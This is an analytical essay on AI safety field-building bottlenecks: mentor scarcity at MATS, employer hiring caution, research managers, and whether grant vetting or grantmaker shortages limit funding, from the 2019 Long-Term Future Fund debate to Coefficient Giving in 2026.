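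MATS's growth supports Worley on the number of people willing to mentor. The programme accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It chooses mentors largely by how much it expects their research to reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of them and what else they would do with their time. Not all of the rejected 73% would necessarily have been good mentors, but MATS may turn away capable supervisors because it has doubts about their research topic or already has enough people working on it. For example, after winter 2023–24 it planned to reduce the share of mentors in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

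Matching mentors with mentees also needs someone to keep doing it. AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, a project set up for this purpose, was no longer active by August 2023, according to a reply to *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?* (Berggren, 2023). Berggren had asked why well-funded programmes turned away qualified applicants when graduate schools were about as selective and offered more extensive mentoring. Another reply cited Ben Garfinkel, director of the AI governance research centre GovAI. He had put the acceptance rate for its summer fellowship at about 5% and said it was rejecting people who seemed really promising.

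Abby Hoskin replied to Berggren that the field is young and interest in it has risen suddenly, so newcomers outnumber experts, who are also needed for their own work. This explains much of the difference from graduate schools. An established discipline draws its supervisors from several decades of former students, and each professor needs to train only one successor in a career to keep the number of professors steady. Universities pay professors partly to teach, and a doctoral student stays long enough to produce results that make up for the supervisor's time, whereas a ten-week fellow often leaves just as they become useful.

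### What employers told MATS

Employers face a similar problem after the fellowship, because a junior hire needs supervision for much longer than ten weeks. MATS has asked employers about this twice. For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and other figures in the field, promising them anonymity. They began by investigating the frequent claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders, and judged it partly accurate.

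The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than original ideas. Groups with fewer than ten staff usually had a founder with plenty of ideas and were generally short of money. By about 20 staff, they seemed to need managers badly. In the discussion below the report, one of its authors said many interviewees wanted something like 50 more people to run experiments, ten to manage them and one or two to supply new ideas. The author thought each research programme could probably absorb more than 100 experimenters if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money.

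The same author estimated that one new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. If half of a team's output depends on having a manager, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 researchers, provided the organisation can find people to fill the team. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report had understated the need for managers. The team expected management capacity to limit its growth and was struggling to fill the post, because it wanted someone who knew research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

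John Teichman conducted the second study, which consisted of 23 interviews, in late 2025. The interviewees came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose these organizations using its own knowledge of the field. Few interviews concerned governance. The results are impressions, so they can't show how common each problem is.

According to the report, organisations short of senior supervisors can't train juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. Since these organisations can't risk a mistake, they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They learn less from interviews, credentials and even publications. MATS thinks this is why fellowships matter so much for hiring, as they give a mentor time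 to observe someone.

Scarce supervision makes employers cautious about whom they hire. Suppose, for illustration, that a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, and that half of the people hired on a good résumé succeed, compared with 90% of those with a trusted reference. On average, 1.5 of three juniors hired on résumés would succeed, compared with 2.7 of three hired on references. An employer with twice the supervision could hire six people on their résumés and expect three to succeed, but an employer with only three places has a strong reason to ignore anyone its colleagues don't know.

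However, employers would probably favour trusted references even if supervisors had time to spare. Open Philanthropy needed about two months to recognise a good analyst in its 2018 trials, and a reference from someone who has already worked with a candidate for that long can spare an employer a similar trial. Heavy reliance on references is therefore weak evidence that supervision is scarce. The interviewees' direct statements are better evidence, although a manager who prefers experienced hires may find a lack of supervisors a convenient explanation for that preference. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it provides the mentored experience that the report recommends and asks for donations at the end of the report.

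Some large, established organisations were a clear exception in the interviews, because they had the capacity to take on more people but were held back by internal headcount limits. Interviewees also often found a three-month project too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, which complicates the case for short fellowships.

The shortage looks broader in the second report. In 2024 it mainly affected mid-sized organisations, but by late 2025 MATS described a lack of senior supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organisations in general. This may reflect a real change, because many small groups had time to grow large enough to need managers. But the two studies had different interviewers and samples and covered somewhat different topics, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

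### Supervisors outside the field

Career advisers at 80,000 Hours agree that the lack of mentors makes it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety, though they think it's often still worth trying. But they consider the bottleneck much weaker for people who come through a university or a software job, or who go into governance or other non-technical work, than for those who depend on effective altruism's fellowships. They would recommend the academic and engineering routes in any case, partly because the skills are useful elsewhere if someone never gets a safety job.

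On these routes, people outside the field supervise the newcomers. A doctoral adviser teaches a student to design experiments, and a senior engineer teaches a junior to work in a large codebase, without using any of a safety researcher's time. Mentors who trained elsewhere add a term e to the growth formula, so the factor becomes 1 + kf + e. If the field recruits two such mentors for every five existing ones over three years, the factor rises from 1.6 to 2.0, and annual growth rises from 17% to 26%.

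The employers' accounts support the advisers where the work is close to ordinary engineering. MATS reports that AI companies mostly use their existing engineers to fill jobs building safety measures into products, and that these jobs need skills that usually take years in industry to develop. Research on an existing agenda is a little less like ordinary engineering. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that employers could hire good experimenters from outside, but that these hires might need six months or more of further training. They thought it nearly impossible to hire someone from outside who could already propose new directions in AI safety, because people learn this mainly by thinking about the subject and arguing with others who know it.

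Universities and software companies also can't easily supply the trusted reference. Someone with a doctorate may still need to work with a known safety researcher before employers trust their ability, although a joint paper may take less of that researcher's time than training a beginner. These routes are slow too. If a student starts a doctorate because fellowships are full, the result may take about five years.

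Governance is harder to assess. Interviewees told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and need internships and mentors in government to learn it. Congressional offices and agencies can provide these, so the number of AI safety mentors matters less. But GovAI accepted 5% of applicants in 2023, so governance research, at least, could be just as crowded.

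In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published writing on hiring in the field, Zurek (2026) identified roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships. Most had an abundance of applicants, yet at least a few took fewer people than they had room for, as did many technical fellowships. In those programmes, a lack of suitable applicants, or difficulty in recognising them, seems to have mattered more than a lack of mentors. The figures come from Zurek's own research, which was still unpublished, and Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months. Zurek also warns that much of the other evidence in the review comes from MATS and a few other organisations.

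### Research managers

If good mentors are scarce, a programme can try to use less of their time by employing research managers, who support researchers' planning and progress without having to set the research direction. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by a member of staff at MATS's London office, describes how the programme divides the work. By default, mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research. The research manager helps with everything else, including deadlines, job applications, conflicts within the team, and sleep.

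MATS developed this arrangement in autumn 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his fellows every week, asked how the project was going and what was holding it up, and sent Perez a summary. He said the notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. The following winter MATS offered the service widely, and the median mentor and the median fellow each reported getting 10% more done because of it.

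The median mentor saved only four hours over ten weeks, and the mean was about nine. The earlier figures for communication imply that a mentor with the average load of 2.7 fellows spent between 55 and 82 hours with them in that time. If mentors spent all of the saved time on mentoring, they could take on roughly 7% to 11% more fellows. In the growth formula, an 11% increase in trainees raises growth only from 17% to about 18% a year.

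One reason is that research managers often do things that nobody would otherwise have done. All the mentors who answered thought they could have given some of this help themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. For those mentors' fellows, the research manager mainly provided extra support. Most mentors that winter also had fewer fellows than they wanted, so MATS thought that saving time per fellow was probably not yet increasing the number of places. It expected this to change once the programme had more money.

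The usual case for research managers is that they increase fellows' output. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, cites fellows' own estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. If each manager supports about six fellows, the total gain is 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, or slightly more than one extra fellow's work. Filan thinks it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. With the 14% average from winter 2023–24, the gain would be 0.84 of a fellow's work, and with the median of 10% it would be 0.6. Fellows may also overrate the help of someone who has been kind to them for ten weeks, and Filan's account appeared in a recruitment post. Even so, an extra 0.6 of a fellow's work is a respectable gain from someone who takes none of a mentor's time away from research.

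The more important advantage is that people who would not become mentors can do the job. Filan did a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career and found that he enjoyed talking to researchers about their work. Zurek also says that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, but reports that research managers are particularly hard to find. They still need enough technical knowledge to give useful feedback, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager in winter 2023–24 suggested that theirs could have more research experience. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS nevertheless called people with this combination of skills the low-hanging fruit of building the field.

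Employers can divide the job in the same way. According to yams and colleagues, Google DeepMind and several growing safety organisations had already separated the roles of people manager and research lead. A co-author of the 2024 report, replying to the commenter from Anthropic, predicted that the company would require less of its managers if the shortage became severe.

How far this can go depends on how much of the mentoring only the mentor can do. Some mentors still give much more than half an hour a week. In MATS's *Summer 2026* listings, one group of mentors offered an hour a week by default, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does mathematical work on neural networks, offered at least an hour and said that two or three were not uncommon. If research managers could cut a mentor's total time per fellow from two hours a week to half an hour, each mentor could train 12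 people instead of three over three years, and the number of mentors would grow by about 50% a year. But if fellows who get a quarter of the attention are only a quarter as likely to become mentors, growth would stay at 17% a year.

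## Grant evaluation: the 2019 claim that projects went unfunded for lack of vetting

Newcomers who can't find a mentor or an employer can still apply for a grant to do independent research or to start an organisation that might later hire others. But someone has to judge whether they can do what they propose and, like mentoring, this takes time from people who know the field.

### How a small fund judged an application

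The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations for AI safety and other work meant to improve the long-term future. In 2019 it had five unpaid managers, who fitted the work around other commitments. One of them, Oliver Habryka, explained on the EA Forum how the fund had chosen its grants that spring (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

To find projects, the managers first invited applications for about six weeks and received almost 100. A funder short of time can skip the public call and consider only people its staff already know, which saves a lot of reading but leaves out everyone else.

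Each manager then scored the applications from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and the group met by video to discuss every project that at least one of them liked. A proposal could drop out at this point just because it was hard to follow, without anyone asking its author a question. The fund also turned down requests for less than $10,000. Habryka estimated that administering a grant cost very roughly $2,000, whatever its size.

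Next, the managers contacted referees and interviewed some applicants. Habryka thought it took at least five extra hours, and often ten, to assess someone he knew only from the application form. If nobody put in this time, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Applicants who had worked with a manager or a trusted colleague needed less investigation. A short-staffed funder therefore has a strong reason to rely on acquaintances and references, a practice critics consider unfair to outsiders.

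The managers at first decided by adding up their revised scores. Some of them disliked this, and Habryka thought it favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good over ones that anybody was excited about. They switched to a system in which each manager could allocate part of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague objected. The change made little difference, adding one grant and removing another.

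If half of the 100 applications survived the first screen, investigating those 50 properly would take 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 hours the round already required. (Habryka gave this range for all 100 applications, but at his own rate per application it covers only 50.) At $100 an hour, this would cost at most $50,000, about 5% of the $923,150 the managers recommended in grants. Habryka thought a part-time assistant might be worth paying for, but he didn't know who would manage one. He also said that very few people with a record of good judgement in this area were free to take on so much evaluation. If he was right, the fund could have afforded more evaluators but would have struggled to find them.

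### Alfrink's argument

In *EA is vetting-constrained*, Toon Alfrink (2019) began with the familiar observations that effective altruism had billions of dollars and that many talented people could not find work in it. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use the money to employ these people. He knew at least five of the founders personally.

Alfrink saw this as a problem of delegation, since anyone who hands part of a task to someone else needs a way to tell whether that person can do it. Companies review their employees' work and academics look at prestige and publications, whereas effective altruism relied on hiring people directly or on grantmakers who examined each proposal.

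Alfrink offered two explanations for why the new organisations weren't getting funded. Grantmakers might have high standards, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation, and believe that the new organisations fell short. Or they might have too few staff to judge the organisations, in which case the safest choice was to wait or fund a group they already knew. He thought both were probably true, and that the standards were too high as well.

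Alfrink's evidence for the second explanation was mostly anecdotal. One funder interviewed a start-up and rejected it, then explained that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so gave more weight to references. Another start-up approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, postponed it to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not replied when Alfrink wrote. It had told the start-up that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

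Alfrink also argued that if funders were simply applying a high standard, he would expect some new organisations to pass and some established ones to fail. He thought it very unlikely that every established group did more good with an extra dollar than every new one. Yet in August 2018 a payout from EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, went entirely to established groups, even though the manager responsible thought they were less short of money than before. A commenter replied that the next two payouts had included newer projects, so this evidence was already out of date.

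Alfrink called the post a personal impression and asked readers to prove him wrong. He didn't name the 10 to 20 organisations, so nobody could check whether they deserved funding. He also had a stake in the answer, since he ran RAISE, an AI safety education project, and was temporarily managing the EA Hotel. The hotel housed people working on such projects and had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. At first he posted anonymously, because he feared that criticising funders might harm the projects he was involved in.

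### What the funders replied

Denise Melchin, who managed the EA Meta Fund, had the opposite experience. The fund supported work that helps effective altruism grow or function better, and it had previously found all its grantees through personal contacts. Its *November 2018* report lists eight recipients sharing $129,000, with the largest share, $45,000, going to 80,000 Hours. When the fund then opened to applications, Melchin received far fewer than she had expected and had time to spare.

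She funded about a quarter of the applications. About half were clearly below her standard, and the remaining quarter were borderline. She often investigated the borderline ones further, but her first impression held up. She concluded that her fund was short of mentoring and of active efforts to find projects. A year later, the fund was still receiving only about 12 applications a round, and she had not changed her mind.

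Melchin had time to spare, which is good evidence that her fund had enough evaluators. The small number of applications is weaker evidence that good projects were rare, because some people may not have known they could apply. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round, and twice as many good ones. Its managers guessed that better publicity was the main reason. They also had to read 50% more applications for each good one. However, Melchin had made some enquiries and thought few people were starting projects of the kind she funded.

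Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, roughly agreed with Alfrink but thought vetting wasn't quite the problem. Funders had already made some of the easy grants, and the rest took more work. Someone might have a vague idea, an inexperienced team, or a plan aimed at the wrong goal. The grantmaker had to advise these people as well as judge them, and sometimes had to find them first. She therefore wanted more experienced grantmakers who could also mentor. On her account, hiring people to read proposals faster would do little good, because many weren't ready to fund.

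Zabel also suspected that lowering the standard would be bad for the world, though she said she couldn't easily explain why. Lowering it was the main alternative to hiring more grantmakers, and without her reasons applicants had no way to assess it.

Jan Kulveit, whose proposal for a hierarchy of groups had helped prompt Alfrink's post, thought the scarcest resource was senior experts' time. New staff at a funder would still have to ask the same few experts about any ambitious project. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that venture capitalists invest successfully without being leading experts and often judge the founders instead. Judging the people may work for a training programme or a conference, but it's harder for theoretical research, where a capable person can spend years on an unpromising idea.

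The account from EA Grants, a programme run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), fits Alfrink's second explanation better. The programme received more than 700 applications in its trial round and offered interviews to roughly the top 10%. Staff said they lacked the time to interview more people and that money was not the constraint. They didn't show that the next 10% would have deserved grants, so more interviews might have confirmed the initial rejections.

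EA Grants later had trouble managing even the grants it made. In a review published by CEA (2019), Nicole Ross, who had taken over the programme, found that some grants looked exciting but that she lacked the information to judge the impact of others. The programme made only 11 grants in 2019 and early 2020, worth $199,862 in total, while staff improved its systems. It then stopped considering new grants, according to CEA's review of the year.

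### Telling high standards from missing evaluators

One commenter asked grantmakers what share of applications were clearly good enough, what share clearly weren't, and what share they lacked the time or expertise to judge. The size of the last group would largely settle whether a lack of vetting was holding back funding. A better test would be for a fund to double the hours it spends on evaluation. If it made the same grants, its standards were the limit, and if it found more that it wanted to make, it had been short of evaluators. Melchin did something similar on a small scale when she investigated her borderline cases and kept to her original judgement.

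The two explanations are harder to separate for applications that nobody has examined. Suppose that 30% of such projects would each produce a benefit worth $100,000 after costs, and that the other 70% would each do $50,000 of harm, counting the wasted grant. Funding one without checking has an expected value of

0.3 × $100,000 − 0.7 × $50,000 = −$5,000,

so a sensible funder declines. If a $1,000 investigation could reliably identify the good projects, the expected value would rise to 0.3 × $100,000 − $1,000 = $29,000. The funder who declines without investigating can truthfully say that the application didn't meet the standard, and the applicant can truthfully say that nobody checked.

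If a bad project loses only $20,000, funding without any check is worth $16,000 on average, and a lack of time to vet is no reason to refuse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much damage a bad project can do. Habryka thought unchecked grants would be harmful on average, while some of Alfrink's commenters thought funders worried too much about the movement's reputation, but none of them had measured the harm.

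Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used public information to look into what past recipients had done, without consulting many other people. But even a complete record of the recipients couldn't show whether the fund had turned away equally good applicants. To find out, someone would have to trace the rejected projects that found money elsewhere, and even these would probably be better than the rejected projects that never got funded.

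The answer could also differ between funds because some projects are easier to judge than others. A committee of experienced organisers can assess a proposal for a local group more easily than a mathematical research plan whose value may not become clear for years. Deferring to another funder can therefore be sensible. The EA Meta Fund's *November 2019* report, for example, says the fund's managers left the evaluation of community groups to a specialised programme. This fails when everyone defers to a funder that has no time to evaluate the project, as in Alfrink's second anecdote. A commenter quoted Open Philanthropy as warning that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the community organisations it funded.

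Large funders also have less reason to look closely at small requests. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million in grants a year. If the true total was $200 million, as Todd's later figures suggest, each of 20 people was responsible for $10 million. Someone who divided 2,000 working hours evenly across that sum would have six hours for a $30,000 grant, near the bottom of Habryka's range for the time it takes to investigate a stranger. Large grants to familiar organisations probably take less time per dollar, which leaves more time for small ones, but a grantmaker could still move far more money by concentrating on the large ones.

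### The Long-Term Future Fund's record

Among these funders, the Long-Term Future Fund was the closest to AI safety, and its reports give the most direct support for Alfrink's claim. According to the fund's *November 2018* report, the managers hurried to make grants before the end-of-year giving season and didn't have time to evaluate many applications that looked promising well enough to fund them. They paid out $95,500 and left roughly $24,500 unspent.

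The fund was also short of money. Smaller projects had submitted more than 50 applications, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000, more than twice what the fund contained. Lack of time therefore accounts for only about $24,500 of the funding these projects missed in that round. The billions that Alfrink mentioned belonged to other donors, who would have had to trust the fund's judgement or vet the projects themselves.

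By the next round, the Long-Term Future Fund had more time and about $715,000 from an unexpected donation. Its *April 2019* report records $875,150 paid to 21 recipients in the same month as Alfrink's post. Three established organisations received $250,000 in total, and the other 18 recipients, mostly individuals and newer projects, shared the remaining 71%.

Habryka acknowledged that he had done little to check some of these grants. He felt least confident about the $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety before a doctorate. He had received generally positive reviews of Lummis but had not had time to look into them, and he accepted not checking further partly because the grant was the smallest of the round. He doubted that Alex Turner's line of research would solve the central problems in AI safety, but recommended $30,000 because researchers he trusted were excited about it. He had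 not read Tegan McCaslin's work in any depth, and said he would look much more closely if she applied again.

McCaslin did apply again, and by November the fund had seen drafts of her new research and heard from people who had worked with her. It gave her another $40,000. A small first grant can replace some of the investigation because it gives the funder work to judge. Alfrink recommended this approach in 2021. He wanted funders to make first grants freely but for short periods, talk to recipients regularly, and stop paying once they lost confidence. His own monthly talks with a funder had helped him decide to close RAISE. But when the Meta Fund rejected a later application, which he had given a 20% chance, he learned almost nothing from the reply.

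The fund didn't always defer to other funders. It gave $50,000 to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, after the Meta Fund had turned it down. It also agreed with EA Grants which of them should fund AI Safety Camp. This is some evidence against Alfrink's account of funders waiting for one another, although his anecdotes came from an earlier period and may have involved different funders.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report, Habryka described a limit closer to the one Zabel had noticed. He had many ideas for better projects, but the fund could mostly only choose among its applicants, and he had little time to help them improve their plans. He often supported a project because it was one of the few of its type. He roughly estimated that the August grants were 25% less cost-effective than the previous round's, though he still considered them strong.

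The fund was short of time again in November 2019, when Habryka (2019) apologised for brief explanations and based several recommendations largely on testimonials. The fund still granted about $1.76 million over its three rounds that year, close to the $2 million its managers had thought they could comfortably give in a year. About $1.5 million of this went to recipients other than the three established organisations, nearly twice the $800,000 a year the managers had expected to find for smaller projects. Alfrink therefore seems to have been right that newer projects could use more money, at least by the fund's own standard. But the fund had gained money and time together, so one can't tell from its spending which had held it back more.

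The fund's reasons for rejecting applications were similarly mixed. In the spring discussion, Habryka mentioned plans that seemed good but came from people he couldn't assess without a lot more time, and plans with risks that would have taken considerable effort to explain to the applicant. Others were unclear, had little to do with the fund's purpose, or seemed unlikely to work. The first two reasons support Alfrink's claim, but most of the others would probably have led to rejection at a well-staffed fund too. Habryka didn't count how many of the 70 or more rejected applications fell into each group.

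Alex Zhu, who had recommended several of the more theoretical AI safety grants, left the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2020. Habryka decided to spend less time on the fund, and wrote in its *April 2020* report that this was because he had become less excited about what it could add. That September the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced two new managers, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who both worked on AI safety or strategy. The fund had looked for people with this background so that it could evaluate grants in these areas more carefully, and it expected to receive more good applications.

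## The shortage of grantmakers since money became plentiful

The Long-Term Future Fund's new managers soon had far more applications to read. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. These figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), in which Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, announced that she was stepping down. She thought the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, and she took a fair share of the blame.

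The managers still worked part-time, generally 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal had replaced the three yearly rounds with rolling applications, which she thought brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. But managers could no longer plan around a few busy weeks and had to track many separate deadlines. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, and each decision became harder because there was less money elsewhere. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median reply took 29 days, and a few applicants waited much longer.

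If ten managers had each worked five hours a week, they would have had about three hours for each application. In 2019, Habryka thought that investigating a stranger took at least five extra hours. Yet the fund's acceptance rate rose from 16% in 2020 to 30% in the later period. Better applications may explain some of the rise, but the lack of time seems to have caused delays and less thorough checks more than it reduced the number of grants.

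Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, replied to Bergal that another problem was managers' heavy reliance on personal networks and other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money. She said managers also tended to fund individuals, because a new organisation with a large budget took too long to evaluate.

Hiring more managers was difficult because good researchers generally wanted to do research, and Bergal was not convinced they should do otherwise. Lowering the standard for new managers had also disappointed her. She could not tell how far to trust a weaker evaluator's summary, so she read the whole application herself, which added work where the fund was already slowest. She thought another arrangement could plausibly work better. Joel Becker, a commenter, suggested that junior evaluators could rate how much harm a grant might do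 and refer only the risky ones to a senior colleague.

### The claim in 2026

Funders with about a hundred times as much to give now make the same complaint. Julian Hazell worked as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team for two and a half years and left in early 2026. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If these 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

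At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly met the standard get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He did not say how many. He also argued that more grantmakers would bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone skilled can find projects for them. In 2019, Alfrink had made a similar claim about lost projects, but he was guessing at funders' reasons without Hazell's inside knowledge.

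Two months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He said Coefficient routinely finished hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned.

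Delaying spending by a year does less harm than losing the money. If a dollar spent next year does 20% less good than a dollar spent now, delaying $30 million by a year is as bad as losing $6 million. But this assumes that staff will have time to spend it next year. If they are fully occupied with that year's money, the $30 million will be delayed again and the loss will grow.

Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, seem to have a growing backlog of money to give away. They gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That is about 3% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation, Good Ventures. They want to give away most of their money as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. A lack of grantmakers may be only one reason for the backlog, since much of their giving goes to global health.

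### Why active grantmaking takes so much time

Muehlhauser's team wants more staff mainly for active grantmaking, which means identifying a gap and recruiting someone to fill it. A grantmaker first works out what an area lacks by reading and by talking to researchers, founders and other funders. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. The grantmaker then outlines a project, looks for a founder, persuades them to leave their current work and helps them get started. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation.

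Suppose renewing a grant takes 40 hours of staff time and moves $4 million, while finding a gap in the field and a founder to fill it takes 600 hours and moves $2 million. The renewal moves $100,000 per hour and the new project about $3,300. The new project could still be the better use of time if it would not otherwise exist and the existing grantee could have found another donor.

Coefficient closed its request for proposals in AI governance partly to free staff for this work, though Muehlhauser would have preferred to have enough staff for both. The closure made it harder for people who already had a plan to get a funder to read it. It also means the shortage depends partly on how Coefficient chooses to work.

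How much time a grantmaker has for each grant depends on the funder's method. Roughly, a grantmaker responsible for $20 million who works 2,000 hours a year, and spends a third of them on things other than grants, as Hazell guessed he did, has about 1,330 hours left. That allows 67 hours for each of 20 grants of $1 million, but less than seven for each of 200 grants of $100,000. A funder that mostly made large grants to applicants would have plenty of time to examine them, but time runs short when the grants are small or the funder has to create the project.

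Two of Muehlhauser's claims are also hard to reconcile. He expected most of his team's new staff time to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which move less money per hour, yet he expected each recruit to move over $30 million. Both can be true only if new projects receive very large grants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began offering such grants through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to *Open Thread 451*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog. A recruit could reach $30 million with two $20 million grants but would need 15 grants of $2 million.

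One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the value of extra grantmakers depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works. The commenter believed AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so extra people to read applications would achieve little. In the commenter's view, grantmakers might do more good by working on the problems themselves, unless they could turn other people into strong applicants. The commenter expected this to be very hard, because most field-building is.

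Funders have offered examples but no success rate. Muehlhauser reported strong results, many with founders from outside Coefficient's immediate networks, but did not name any. Hazell said many of the most impressive cases he knew were too sensitive to discuss. In one public case, Hazell encouraged the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) to start a fellowship and recommended a grant for it. 80,000 Hours says IAPS had already considered the idea, but that his advice and the grant were decisive.

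Hazell's best-known example is the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to the programme that became MATS, then a side project run by people connected with a Stanford student initiative. The founders already had the idea, so the grant is evidence for taking chances on small proposals rather than for funders finding projects of their own. A funder that concentrates on finding projects has less time to consider small proposals.

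### How much money may be coming

Much of the urgency comes from money that donors do not yet have. According to 80,000 Hours, the founders of Anthropic have promised four-fifths of their fortunes to charity, and the OpenAI Foundation has hundreds of billions of dollars at its disposal. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. 80,000 Hours reports that she estimated annual spending at between $37 billion, a tenth of those assets, and $100 billion.

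Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects about $40 billion a year. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the figure is a model's projection that depends on both companies going public, and that nobody has committed the money.

These forecasts cover giving to every cause, and nobody knows what share AI safety will receive. The table applies three invented shares to Ransohoff's range and assumes each grantmaker handles $20 million a year.

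| Share going to AI safety | Extra money a year | Extra grantmakers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4–1 billion | 19–50 |
| 5% | $1.9–5 billion | 93–250 |
| 10% | $3.7–10 billion | 185–500 |

At 1%, the field might need to double its grantmaking staff at most, and at 10% it would need several times as many grantmakers as it has now. 80,000 Hours asks for dozens of new grantmakers, which is modest by comparison and would be reasonable even if annual giving only doubled from its 2026 level.

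The money could also shrink. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) noted in November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. He asked people who knew the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. If giving fell in proportion, Ransohoff's $37 billion would become about $7 billion. Chen suspected that established donors such as Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI, so their giving could fall at the same time.

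Even if the money arrives, there may be few organisations to give it to. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, and even fewer that can use large political donations. He fears that newly rich AI staff will either give these groups more than they can use well, provoking a backlash, or hold back. Extra grantmakers would not help much if they only chose among the same few groups, but they would if they could start new ones. Leicht's argument therefore favours active grantmaking, provided such grantmaking works.

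Funders' staffs have grown more slowly than their budgets. Hazell estimated from team lists that Coefficient's staff working on catastrophic risks grew 2 to 2.5-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year. Coefficient's planned AI safety giving for 2026 is about 2.5 times its 2025 total, so this budget would grow at least as much in one year as the staff did in three. New foundations may also recruit from existing ones, which doesn't increase the total number of grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its grants in life sciences and health (Fortune, 2026), and Hazell himself moved to another funder, the Astralis Foundation.

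### Why known organisations still lack money

Scott Alexander doubted that Coefficient needed more staff to spend its money. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered them as quick examples, but if he was right, Coefficient could grant $50 million without searching for recipients.

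Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why one that Coefficient rates highly might still be short of money:

- It may want a wider range of funders, and money from other donors is harder to find.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard for additional grants.
- It may have found a use for more money only recently, and Coefficient cannot afford to reassess every grantee every few months.
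- It may be waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, with nobody free to do it soon.

Another commenter pointed out that nearly all five had received Coefficient grants, most of them within the past year.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. Since Muehlhauser did not say which reasons applied to which groups, a lack of staff could explain all of Alexander's $50 million or none of it. The second reason counts against staff being the main constraint, because it means Coefficient leaves some money unspent even when it knows of a worthwhile use for it.

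Coefficient may still be right to hold that money back. If a year's delay reduces a dollar's value by 20%, as in the earlier example, Coefficient should wait only if an extra dollar for METR does less than 80% as much good as a dollar for a well-chosen grant that Coefficient lacks the staff to make today. Coefficient has not published the figures outsiders would need to check this. Alexander's objection is therefore only partly right, in that Coefficient could probably give away much more money with its present staff, but at a lower return than it wants.

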